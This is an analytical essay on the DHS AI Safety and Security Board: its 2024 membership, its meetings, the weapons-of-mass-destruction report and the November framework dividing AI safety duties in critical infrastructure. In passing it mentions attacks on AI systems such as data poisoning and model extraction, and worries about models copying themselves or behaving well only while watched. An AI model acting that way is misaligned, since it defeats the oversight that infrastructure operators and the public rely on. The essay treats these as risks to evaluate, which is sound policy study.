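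Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technologist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought the board covered too many sectors. In a commentary for Federal News Network a week after the announcement, he wrote that the 16 sectors made up well over half of the American economy and included ride-sharing, office buildings, cosmetics and casinos. He argued that no group of 22 people could give useful advice on all of it. He wanted the board to start with the electricity grid, water, energy, planes, trains and hospitals, which he considered truly essential.

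His shorter list is a fairer test than the official one, which covers businesses such as casinos, whose absence from the board nobody would seriously criticize. But the board still covered the shorter list poorly. Delta represented aviation, and Occidental represented one kind of energy. The only member connected to the grid or water was the mayor of a city that owns utilities, and no railway company or hospital had a seat. DHS left 13 seats empty, so the board's size doesn't explain these gaps.

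DHS already met infrastructure owners through sector coordinating councils, committees in which companies from one sector deal with the government on security, so a water utility had a way to talk to DHS about AI. But DHS had no regular meeting where AI developers and operators talked to each other, and providing one was one of the two tasks it set the board at the outset. That would explain why it started with the developers, but not why Adobe, which is best known for design software, was more urgent to include than a bank or a hospital.

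So the board's subject is a decent reason for leaving out people who study the loss of control over AI, but it poorly explains DHS's choice of members. Even that reason has limits, because DHS noted in the same press release that Biden had told the department to reduce the risk of people using AI to create weapons of mass destruction. Catastrophic risk was part of the department's work, though not obviously part of the board's.

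### Security specialists

Biden had asked for advice on "security, resilience, and incident response", so it is odd that none of the board's 22 members had a job that mainly consisted of defending computer systems or investigating break-ins. Robbins and Krishna did run companies that sell security products, Warden ran a defence contractor with a cyber business, and Chowdhury's organisation tested AI models. Joseph Thacker, the security researcher who complained about the conflict of interest over open models, also told ITPro that the board should write "a practical implementation standard" for AI security. Most chief executives would delegate such detailed technical work.

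DHS had already appointed such people to another board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber attacks. Biden had also called for that board by executive order, and DHS had also set it up under section 871. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists 15 people, of whom eight were federal officials, including the National Cyber Director and senior figures from the FBI and the National Security Agency. The seven outsiders included Katie Nickels, director of intelligence operations at the security company Red Canary, and Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike. Some of these members joined in May 2024. The members leaving were also specialists, according to CyberScoop, and included Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and Chris Novak of Verizon's threat research centre.

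Google's representative on the Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, was Heather Adkins, its vice president for security engineering, who served as deputy chair. For the AI board, DHS instead chose Pichai, who runs Google's parent company.

Who sits on a board probably affects what it is willing to write. In April 2024, the month DHS announced the AI board, the Cyber Safety Review Board published its report on Chinese hackers who had broken into Microsoft's email service and read the email of senior American officials. The report found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. A board that included Microsoft's chief executive would probably not have written that.

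Still, the two boards had different jobs. An investigation needs people who can read logs and don't mind offending a company, while a board that wants the whole industry to adopt the same practices needs people who can agree to them on the industry's behalf. DHS clearly valued security specialists, since it gave them a board with real work to do. It didn't think it needed them on the AI board, or perhaps assumed that the chief executives would bring their own staff's advice.

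### Civil rights leaders as a counterweight

Three members, Hewitt, Wiley and Givens, fit neither the industry explanation nor the infrastructure explanation. Perhaps Mayorkas appointed them to push back against the companies. Biden had not required him to include such members, but Mayorkas made a point of mentioning "leaders in the civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy communities" when he described the board to reporters, as The Record noted.

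He also seems to have listened to them. The day after the board first met, in May, he told a security conference in San Francisco that the members had presented civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*. The field was divided on this. Many people who worked on catastrophic risk used "AI safety" to mean preventing disasters and treated discrimination as a separate subject.

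But three people could do little to offset thirteen. Adding Li, Chowdhury and Turner Lee makes six, and assumes that all six would have wanted the same things. DHS gave them no special powers in the founding notice, such as a right to publish a dissent. A civil rights lawyer is also better placed to notice that a utility's AI system cuts off customers in some neighbourhoods sooner than in others than to challenge a company's claim that its model won't help a hacker. However, Givens's organisation employed technologists, and Chowdhury tested models professionally.

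Mayorkas's words suggest that he regarded discrimination as one of the dangers of AI in infrastructure and wanted people who understood it. The rule about representatives made Hewitt and Wiley easy to appoint, since they led organisations that had spoken for particular groups of Americans for decades. Catastrophic-risk researchers would say that they speak for everybody, which gives them little claim to represent a particular group on a board of representatives.

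### Other appointments in the same administration

In mid-April 2024, less than two weeks before DHS announced the board, the Commerce Department gave a catastrophic-risk researcher a senior job, which is strong evidence against the conclusion that the administration thought little of such researchers. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* confirms that Raimondo named Paul Christiano as Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, focusing on capabilities that could threaten national security, and to contribute guidance on reducing the risks.

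Christiano fits the definition as well as anyone. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on making future AI systems act in line with human interests, and had started a project to test companies' models from outside, which became a separate organisation, METR. Before that, he ran a team at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline because he had once publicly put the chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity at 50%.

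One appointment doesn't establish a policy, and the other six people in the institute's leadership had different backgrounds. Adam Russell, the Chief Vision Officer, trained as an anthropologist and had run research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, joined from the Stanford institute that Li co-directed to handle relations with civil society. But Christiano's job mattered more than the number of leaders who shared his background, because he was in charge of the tests. He was also a government employee, paid for his own judgement, rather than a company's representative.

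The National AI Advisory Committee had a more varied membership than the DHS board. Congress created it in a 2020 law to advise the president on AI, and the Commerce Department named its first 27 members in April 2022. It operated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and held open meetings. Its members included several university researchers, such as the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. Most of its company representatives ranked below chief executive. But like the DHS board, it had no obvious independent catastrophic-risk researcher. The closest was probably Jack Clark, who had founded Anthropic with Amodei and others and worked on policy there.

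The Commerce committee was open and had a wider choice of members, yet it had the same gap, which is evidence against blaming the gap on secrecy or on chief executives. The committee's gap is slightly easier to excuse because Commerce chose the members seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were discussing extinction. DHS no longer had that excuse when it announced its board in April 2024.

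These appointments look more like a division of labour than a judgement on one group of researchers. Commerce tested the most dangerous models and hired someone who had spent years thinking about how to test them. DHS dealt with the companies that make and use AI, and appointed their leaders. This left Mayorkas with nobody on his board who had both the technical background and the freedom to disagree if a member company told him that its new model posed no serious threat to the power grid. For a second opinion, he would have had to ask Commerce.

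### The board and Haas's "epistemic community"

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a group of experts whose shared knowledge shapes what governments do. Peter Haas, in a 1992 article in *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a set of policies they want adopted. Haas's best-known example was the group of marine scientists and officials who helped persuade the countries around the Mediterranean, several of them hostile to each other, to cooperate against pollution.

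The members of the DHS board were professionals, and most were recognised in some field. They may also have shared a few values, at least wanting AI to be safe, but they had no common account of what goes wrong. Bastian worried about disruption to air transport, Krishna about cyber attacks and Wiley about hate speech. They also did not agree on what counts as evidence. An engineer might accept a failure rate from a test, while a civil rights lawyer might look for a pattern in how a company had treated its customers. They could agree on a policy only by negotiating it.

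Haas also wrote that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. A board member who represents an organization has to carry on, like an interest group. Su, for example, would still have spoken for AMD if everything she believed about AI had turned out to be wrong. The board was a meeting of interests, some very well informed, and Mayorkas could learn from it what they would accept.

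Catastrophic-risk researchers come much closer to Haas's definition. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "AI safety epistemic community" that grew around online forums, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. They criticize the community and how much it owes to a few philosophical movements and their donors. Its researchers share beliefs about causes, above all that companies may build systems too capable for them to control, and many want similar policies.

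In 2024 these researchers lacked general recognition. Nobody can check whether the chance of doom is 50% or 5% the way a second marine biologist can check a measurement of the mercury in a bay, and plenty of computer scientists thought the whole question was nonsense. But the same researchers had begun to build tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a program, and other people can repeat those tests. Commerce hired Christiano to run tests of this sort, not for his estimate of the odds.

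## The board's meetings and the department's own AI work, May to November 2024

The board first met on 6 May 2024, ten days after Mayorkas announced it. The next day he described the meeting in a keynote speech and in answers to reporters at the RSA Conference, a large annual cybersecurity industry event in San Francisco. Most of what the public knows about the board's discussions comes from that speech and those answers.

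### The meeting of 6 May

According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, a report from the conference, the members discussed how AI affects infrastructure security and what DHS's own use of AI means for civil rights. Several warned of the "potential perpetuation of implicit bias". A system can pick up bias from its designers, or from tests that left out some groups, and then apply it to everyone it is used on. Mayorkas's remark that civil rights were "part and parcel" of safety came out of this discussion.

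The department's own software came up at the board's first meeting, although DHS had founded the board to advise on power grids, pipelines and similar infrastructure. The founding notice was broad enough to allow this, since it asked for members "having an interest in the duties and authorities of DHS". The department also used AI a good deal. Mayorkas said it already had dozens of uses for the technology, including handling hurricane damage claims, and other officials said they kept a portal listing every use, even the ones DHS had dropped because of concerns. Advice on the department's own AI was probably also the easiest for Mayorkas to act on, because he could order his staff to change their software but could not order most power companies to do so.

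Mayorkas also said the board had started work on defending against malicious uses of AI and its unintended consequences. He told reporters that hostile states wanted to take American technology and use it against the United States, especially where their own technology was behind. He gave no examples of what the members had proposed.

Mayorkas's most ambitious claim, quoted by GovCIO Media, was that the board could play a "very, very significant role" in "driving harmonization", meaning making different countries' AI rules compatible. He wanted to work with international partners, above all the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The board had no power to negotiate, and its members all came from American organisations. But several of them ran companies that sell AI worldwide and deal with regulators in many countries, which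 is presumably what he had in mind. Such companies save money if the rules match, and save the most if they match the lightest set. Mayorkas did not say whether he preferred that or the strictest set, which Hewitt or Wiley might have wanted.

Neither The Record nor GovCIO Media quoted a member on the meeting or named those who had warned about bias. GovCIO Media listed Chowdhury and Turner Lee as members but didn't report anything they said, and neither article mentioned Givens. Their accounts would have been useful because none of the three ran a company selling an AI model. Mayorkas had picked the members, chaired the meeting and was promoting the board to security professionals, so he had reason to give a flattering account. He described concerns that the members shared but no disagreements. It is hard to believe there were none in a group that included OpenAI, an oil company and the Leadership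 Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* gave a second account of the May meeting in November. It reported that the members had identified several problems, including a lack of common approaches to deploying AI, physical security flaws, and a reluctance to share information within industries. It did not mention bias. Both accounts can be true, because a meeting of that size covers many subjects, but the later list looks as if it was selected with hindsight. DHS had just published a framework setting out who is responsible for what, and such a document is supposed to solve a lack of common approaches.

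### The later meetings

DHS had planned to convene the board every quarter. On that schedule, it would have met again in about August and November 2024, before DHS dismissed the members in January. Only the May meeting has a known date, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the later two took place. There also appears to be no public agenda, minutes or attendance list for any of the three meetings. Mayorkas had exempted the board from the open-meeting rules, so DHS had no duty to publish this information.

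The board may have met more than once. DHS prepared the framework in consultation with the members between May and November, and when Mayorkas presented it to reporters on 14 November, he said that they had already embraced the guidelines, according to FedScoop. He also called it "exceedingly rare" for leading AI developers to engage directly with civil society on such questions. That suggests some joint discussion, though the May meeting alone might have justified the remark. The rest of the consultation could have happened at further meetings, or DHS staff could have sent drafts to each member's office and collected comments.

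Mayorkas said he had also spoken with individual companies and organisations about what they were doing to put the guidelines into practice. There is nothing improper about that, and a chief executive may be franker in private than in front of competitors. But if DHS settled much of the framework in separate conversations, Wiley would not have known what Altman had asked for and could not have responded to it, and the board would have been less of a forum than DHS had promised.

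Harrell, the mayor of Seattle, spoke publicly about his membership, though not about any meeting. City of Seattle's *Mayor Harrell Supports Safe and Secure Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), posted on 26 November, noted that he was the only mayor on the board and praised the framework as a thoughtful balance of opportunity and risk. It also listed uses the city saw for AI in its own utilities and roads, such as distributing power, monitoring contaminants and improving traffic flow. His office didn't say whether he had raised these uses with the board. GeekWire reported that a week earlier, at a technology industry event, he had talked about dealing with the incoming Trump administration and about using AI for simple jobs such as filling out police reports.

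### The roadmap and the operator guidelines

Little is known about the board's meetings, and the other AI documents that DHS published in 2024 are not a record of them. In a release of 29 April, the Department of Homeland Security (2024) presented new safety guidelines and a report on weapons, and listed the board and an AI roadmap among its recent achievements. The board cannot have advised on any of these documents because it had not yet met.

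Mayorkas and Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer and chief AI officer, announced the roadmap on 18 March, almost six weeks before the board existed. In a letter in the roadmap, quoted by Government Technology, Mayorkas called it "the most detailed AI plan put forward by a federal agency to date". It was mainly a plan for DHS's own use of AI, with three pilot projects. According to Akin Gump's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024), investigators would test a large language model that summarises material for cases involving drugs and child sexual exploitation, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would use generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. The third pilot was for training immigration officers.

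The roadmap overlapped somewhat with the board's work. One of its three lines of effort was to promote AI safety and security nationwide, according to CDO Magazine's *A Peek into Homeland Security's Debut AI Roadmap* (2024). The members' May warning to Mayorkas about bias also applied to the pilots, although DHS had already chosen them by then. For example, a summary that leaves out a fact in someone's favour could mislead an investigator who doesn't read the whole file.

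The safety guidelines are easier to confuse with the board's work because both were for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. DHS published the guidelines on 29 April, a week before the board's first meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the drafting. Its staff could draw on joint assessments by nine federal agencies of AI risk in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Gregory's *DHS establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board*, an article on the website of IBM, whose chief executive sat on the board.

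According to SoS-VO's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure*, the agency sorted the dangers into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. At a water company, for example, a hacker might use a language model to find a flaw in the software that controls the pumps, or feed false readings to an AI system that decides how much chlorine to add. Even without an attack, the system might get the dose wrong after a storm unlike anything in its training data. Following the AI Risk Management Framework, the agency recommended that operators govern their use of AI by deciding who is responsible, map where they use it and what could go wrong there, measure the risks, and manage them.

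SecurityWeek reported that the agency warned operators that the guidelines were broad and would have to be considered within each operator's "specific, real-world circumstances". The board included operators, so it could have worked out what the guidelines meant for an airline or an electricity company.

DHS used the same three categories of risk in the November framework, so government staff had settled on them before the chief executives first met. This is some evidence against the fear that the companies would set the agenda, at least on what counts as a risk. The companies could still have had a great deal of influence over who should do what about those risks.

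### The weapons report

Biden had also asked DHS to assess whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, then led by Mary Ellen Callahan, wrote a 24-page report to the president. The office finished it in late April 2024, and DHS released excerpts on 29 April. The full text came out on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, although Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gives the date as 24 June.

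The office concluded that AI could make it easier to plan and carry out such attacks. It focused on chemical and biological weapons. In *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan told Nover that AI was further along in those fields and that some models already contained chemical and biological formulas. The Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.

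Some chemical and biological AI models often failed or made things up, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024), though the office expected them to become more accurate. Callahan described any attack with weapons of mass destruction as "low probability, but high impact" and said that studying the subject had made her more sanguine. She said that AI was still at an early stage and that the companies developing the models were working with her office. She added that physically making such a weapon remains hard. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could make it easier. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported her office's warning that these laboratories could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. The office wanted more oversight of access to them.

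Many of the recommendations concerned training data and the release of models. The office wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to how dangerous a germ is, out of public databases that AI could train on. It suggested a standard set of test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", although FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that it was unclear what this would involve. It also proposed that outsiders test models before release, that developers report hazards afterwards, and that suppliers of high-risk tools check who their customers are. People who reported a danger, including one they had created by accident, might get protection from prosecution. The recommendations were not binding, and Callahan said the office was not asking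 for new powers or regulations at first, though the protection from prosecution might require a new power or regulation.

DHS worked quite seriously on a catastrophic risk, but gave the job to its weapons specialists. The report covers people misusing AI but does not study AI escaping human control, which many catastrophic-risk researchers also worry about.

The office did recommend using the board to share information, establish best practices and reduce the risks from AI with both peaceful and weapons-related uses, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). The board's remit arguably allowed this, since chemical plants and hospitals are both critical infrastructure and an engineered disease would quickly overwhelm the hospitals. But a DHS spokesperson told reporters that the office would follow up through existing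 federal coordination groups and efforts led by the White House, and did not mention the board in the statement that Defense One published. It is not known whether the board's members discussed the report.

They would have been an odd group to settle some of its proposals. One was for detailed rules on how developers release source code and model weights, which would matter most to companies that publish their weights. Meta, the largest such company in America, had no seat on the board, while OpenAI and Anthropic did. Callahan said that open models were not the focus of the report and that she cared more about the data that went into a model. Still, if that board had written best practices for releasing weights, it would almost certainly have confirmed Thacker's suspicions.

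The office had sought advice beyond the board. Mayorkas wrote in the report that the contributors included experts in AI and in these weapons, the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academics and "third-party model evaluators", who test AI models they did not build. Chowdhury was the only board member who did that kind of work, and her organisation was better known for testing models for bias than for risks involving these weapons.

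## The framework of November 2024

DHS published the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" on 14 November 2024, nine days after Trump won the presidential election. The 35-page document is the board's only known major product. In it, DHS divided the work of keeping AI safe in critical infrastructure among the organisations that build, host, buy and oversee it. The account below is based on the department's announcement and on analyses by law firms and journalists.

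Mayorkas told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the drafting and had helped make the guidelines practical, Federal News Network reported. He had said in April that the board would not focus on theory, and he now described the framework as "not a document that advances theories". Companies such as OpenAI and Northrop Grumman and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology had worked on the guidelines since May, according to Silicon UK's *US Releases Security Advice For AI In Critical Infrastructure*. There appears to be no public draft, and no record of which member asked for which passage.

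*DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, names DHS and the board as joint publishers. However, the board could only advise the secretary under its founding notice, so DHS was responsible for the text.

### Kinds and levels of risk

DHS sorted the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation. Miliard's *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere* credits the board with helping to identify these categories, but CISA had already used them in its April guidelines for operators. *Security Snippets*, a summary of those guidelines by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives examples of each.

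In an attack using AI, someone might send autonomous machines against a physical target, release malware that chooses its own next step, or write a convincing message that tricks an engineer into giving up a password. Attacks on AI systems include corrupting the data a system relies on, feeding it inputs designed to fool it, and knocking it out of service. An attacker can also question a model repeatedly until its answers reveal its training data (inversion) or provide enough information to build a copy (extraction). Failures of design and implementation can happen without an attacker, and they include statistical bias, poor maintenance, staff trusting a system too much or too little, and brittleness, which means that a system breaks down when conditions differ slightly from those it trained on.

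These categories describe how problems start. DHS and the board also ranked risks by how far the damage could spread, according to an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The lowest of the four levels is damage to a single facility or its direct suppliers, which interrupts service to a local population. The second covers problems across a sector, such as AI systems failing at energy or water utilities, or someone using AI to target election infrastructure. The third covers effects that spread from one sector to others, as when a cyber attack on technology companies cuts off their customers. DHS also put the environmental effects of AI's growth at this level, though they are an odd fit because they build up gradually and can happen without an attack or a mistake.

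The highest level of the scale covers AI that has a widespread impact on safety or rights, or that significantly helps someone develop, make or use conventional, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore includes both a central worry of catastrophic-risk researchers and the main concern of the board's civil rights leaders.

DHS meant the ranking to help decide which risks to manage first. A single list of instructions for everyone would have made little sense, though, because a water company can do a lot to prevent a local outage but almost nothing to stop a language model from helping someone make nerve gas, which is a job for the model's developer.

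### Who should do what

DHS wrote recommendations for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. According to Government Technology, Mayorkas named the same five when he described the board's membership to reporters, so the document's divisions follow the board's, at least as he saw them.

The category of AI developer covers any organisation that develops or trains AI models or applications, or gives others access to them, so a small software firm that builds a product on OpenAI's model is a developer, as is OpenAI. An organisation can also have more than one role. Microsoft rents out computing power and develops models, and the City of Seattle is both a government and an owner of utilities.

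DHS sorted the tasks into five areas of responsibility. The table, based on Baker McKenzie's summary, lists the main tasks for the three groups that supply and use the technology.

| Area | Cloud and computing providers | AI developers | Infrastructure operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing environments | Vet hardware and software suppliers; control access; protect buildings | Control access to models and data; plan for incidents | Secure existing computer systems |
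| Responsible model and system design | Report vulnerabilities | Build in security from the start; check that models fit human values | Buy responsibly; assess each use and its risks; add safety mechanisms and human oversight |
| Data governance | Keep data confidential and available | Respect privacy and individual choice; promote good data and outputs | Protect customer data; manage what they collect and how they use it |
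| Safe and secure deployment | Test systems | Limit access according to risk; label AI-generated content; evaluate real-world risks; be open with customers and the public | Keep up basic cybersecurity; train staff; tell consumers about AI use |
| Monitoring performance and impact | Watch for anomalies; provide ways to report harmful activity | Watch for unusual or hostile activity; tell others about risks; support independent assessments | Track and share performance data; retest after incidents; keep backups |

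Much of this is ordinary security practice, and perhaps half the table would be familiar to a bank with a good security department. Alston & Bird, another law firm, noted that lawyers and security staff would often expect a reasonable programme to include measures such as vetting suppliers and keeping an incident response plan.

The framework asked less of civil society, a term that covers non-profits, labour unions and academia, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Mayorkas had appointed no union leader to the board. DHS encouraged these organisations to help write standards, educate policymakers and the public, and research ways to test AI for use in infrastructure. Independent catastrophic-risk researchers would belong to this group, so they had a role in the framework although they had no seat on the board. But they would have to persuade a developer to let them see an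 unreleased model, since DHS had no power to require access and the recommendations created none.

DHS wanted governments to respond to emergencies, fund basic research on AI safety, work with other countries on common norms, and use AI responsibly in their own services. It also wanted them to advance standards through laws and regulations, although the framework itself was voluntary and AI companies had helped write it.

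### A water utility and its pumps

Suppose a city's water utility buys a tool that uses an AI model to set the speed of its pumps. The tool reads pressure and flow sensors around the city, predicts demand for the next few hours, and runs the pumps hardest when electricity is cheap. A software firm developed the tool, which runs in a large cloud company's data centre. The tasks in this example are the ones DHS recommended.

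Before the sale, the cloud company should have vetted its own suppliers, restricted who can log in and protected its building. The developer should have tested the tool under normal conditions and a wide range of others, and looked for biases, security flaws and ways it might fail. According to Alston & Bird, the developer should also give the utility enough information to assess the risks itself. For a pump controller, that might include whether the training data had any examples of burst mains.

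Responsibility for vetting the customer is less clear. DHS asked developers to limit access to their models according to risk, so the firm might reasonably confirm that the buyer is a water utility before handing over software that runs pumps. The law firms' accounts describe cloud companies vetting their suppliers and watching for suspicious activity, but don't mention them checking who their customers are. A city utility is easy to identify, so this gap would matter more if someone rented computing power from the same cloud company under a false name to practise attacking the tool.

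The utility then has to decide how much the tool may do by itself. DHS recommended appropriate human involvement in consequential decisions that could harm infrastructure. The utility might let the tool adjust pump speeds within narrow limits and have an operator approve any larger change. It should also secure its existing computers, train its staff, keep another way of running the pumps, and tell the public that it uses AI.

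Once the tool is running, all three organisations monitor it, and each can see something different. The cloud company might spot a login from an unusual place. The developer might notice the model behaving strangely or someone trying to manipulate it. Only the utility knows whether water still reaches people's taps at the right pressure. DHS encouraged operators to share this kind of information with developers and researchers.

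Suppose a water main bursts. The AI tool treats the leak as ordinary demand and speeds up the pumps, draining a storage tank through the break. Pressure falls across a district, and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes. An operator sees the alarm, takes manual control and follows the incident plan, which should cover AI failures. The city tells residents to boil their water. The utility retests the tool and reports the failure to the developer, which should find the fault, fix it and warn other utilities that use the same product.

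The cloud company also has to provide a clear way for customers to report suspicious or harmful activity. DHS suggested using existing channels where possible, such as information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in the same sector warn each other about threats. If the utility suspected that somebody had tampered with its sensors, it could alert WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, and other utilities could check their own.

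This is a sensible division of labour. Without one, a utility can assume that the developer has tested for burst mains while the developer assumes that the utility will. But every step is optional. The developer can sell the tool without that test, and the utility can keep an embarrassing failure to itself. Baker McKenzie compared parts of the framework to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which was meant to make infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents to CISA. In November 2024 CISA had not finished the law's rules, and a controller's misreading of a burst main probably wouldn't count as a cyber incident if no attack had caused it.

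The scheme also gives the utility a lot to do. Many American water utilities are small and have no security specialist, let alone someone who can evaluate an AI model, so in practice they would have to trust the developer. If a utility ran an open model on its own computers, it would also take over the cloud company's tasks, and the developer could no longer monitor how the model behaves in use.

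### Dangerous capabilities and human values

DHS asked AI developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. According to Alston & Bird, this meant having and following a strategy for identifying capabilities related to autonomous activity, the physical and life sciences, cybersecurity and anything else that could affect critical infrastructure. These areas closely match the dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Catastrophic-risk researchers would probably care about this recommendation most, but Baker McKenzie's table of responsibilities omits it.

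In the law firms' accounts, the closest term to loss of control is "autonomous activity." The term is mild, but a developer testing for it would almost have to ask some of the same questions as a catastrophic-risk researcher, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or carry out a long plan without help.

DHS limited the request to capabilities that matter "when deployed in relevant high-risk contexts". That fits the board's remit, since Biden had asked for advice on AI "usage". But some researchers worry about what a very capable model might do inside the company that is still training it, before any infrastructure operator has bought it. The recommendation also appears to cover only identifying the capability. None of the law firms mention a threshold at which a developer should delay a release or stop training.

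Several companies had already made commitments that went further than the DHS recommendation. In September 2023, Anthropic published a scaling policy that linked specific dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar policy that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 16 companies that agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The head of Amazon's cloud business and the chief executives of the other five named companies sat on the board.

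DHS wanted developers to make sure that models reflect human values and goals, with the aim of making them "helpful, accurate, unbiased, and transparent". Catastrophic-risk researchers call a similar aim alignment, but they usually mean something harder, that a model which behaves well under testing would still do so when it was more capable than its overseers or when nobody was checking. The qualities DHS listed read more like a description of a good product. A pump controller could be helpful and accurate every day for a year without showing how it would behave under those other conditions.

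DHS encouraged developers to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure and the people who depend on it. This recommendation could have given the secretary a way around the conflict of interest that Amodei and Altman brought to the board. But the law firms' accounts contain nothing about who chooses the assessor, how much the assessor can see, or whether anyone publishes the result. A company could satisfy a recommendation to "support" assessments by hiring a sympathetic consultant for a brief review.

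The framework includes quite a lot of thinking about catastrophic risk, considering that no independent researcher on the subject sat on the board. It covers what to test for much better than how to respond to bad results. The ideas could have come from the AI companies, from Biden's order, or from the US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance DHS wanted the framework to complement, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered most. In a measured statement carried by Biometric Update, Amodei praised the attention to evaluating capabilities, testing security and protecting companies' internal systems, then called these "key areas for continued analysis and discussion". He apparently regarded the developer section as a beginning.

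### Bias, privacy and civil rights

DHS gave every group a task related to privacy or rights. Cloud companies should use encryption to protect personal data that their customers use to train or adjust models, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers should test for bias and respect people's legal rights, stated choices and reasonable expectations of privacy. Operators should protect customer data and tell the public when they use AI to provide goods, services or benefits. Civil society groups should develop values and safeguards that protect privacy, civil rights, human rights and social well-being, as the organisations led by Givens, Hewitt and Wiley roughly did already.

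DHS made its firmest recommendations to governments. "Public sector entities should not fund discriminatory technologies," it wrote, as quoted by Federal News Network. It said public bodies should also avoid using AI in ways that discriminate or invade privacy, and should make sure companies in every sector protect the rights of individuals and communities. The last recommendation is unusually ambitious for a voluntary document, since a government would normally need a law to carry it out.

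Operators may be the weak point. If a water utility used AI to decide which customers with unpaid bills to disconnect first, the developer could test the system for bias on sample data, but only the utility would know whom it had cut off. DHS asked operators to measure the impact of their systems, and a conscientious utility would take this to include comparing disconnections across neighbourhoods. But the law firms list bias testing among the developer's tasks, and a utility that relied on a list like theirs might think the testing was already done when it bought the tool.

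Civil rights appear more widely in the recommendations than catastrophic risk, which is mostly confined to the developers' tasks and the top of the risk scale. This fits the board's membership, which included three leaders of civil rights or civil liberties groups and no independent catastrophic-risk researcher, but it doesn't prove that the members caused the emphasis. DHS also drew on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination and privacy at length, so DHS staff might have written much of the civil rights material without the board.

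### Voluntary advice and the case against regulation

Mayorkas called the framework "descriptive and not prescriptive", according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024). He said that AI was changing too fast for detailed instructions, and that DHS would revise the text as the industry developed. "Descriptive" does not fit a long list of recommendations, but "not prescriptive" was accurate about the framework's legal effect. DHS set no deadline for adopting the recommendations, no penalty for ignoring them, and no requirement to report on what had been done. *DHS releases AI safety framework focused on critical infrastructure* (Livesay, 2024) quoted DHS as proposing actions that organisations can "consider, adapt, and implement".

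Voluntary guidance can still affect what companies do. Baker McKenzie thought the recommendations were likely to influence industry standards, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent may look at what its industry considers good practice. Customers can also write the recommendations into contracts. If the water utility's lawyers had put the developer's tasks into the purchase contract, the developer would have had to test for burst mains. Kirkland reported that leaders of government contractors were paying attention because they wanted to remain trusted partners.

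Mayorkas also told reporters that if enough organisations adopted the framework, it "could ward off precipitous regulation, legislation" that did not keep pace with business, Defense One reported. He was still working under Biden's order, which had pointed towards making some of the safety guidelines for infrastructure mandatory.

The critics quoted in April had predicted that AI companies would not recommend serious restrictions on themselves. Seven months later, the secretary who had chosen the chief executives presented their voluntary guidelines as a way to avoid hasty laws. This looked bad to anyone who already suspected the board of serving its corporate members. But he may have believed that good voluntary practice works better than bad legislation, a respectable view that he could have held without corporate pressure. He also spoke nine days after an election that had made new federal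 rules on AI unlikely, so he may have chosen arguments that his successors would accept.

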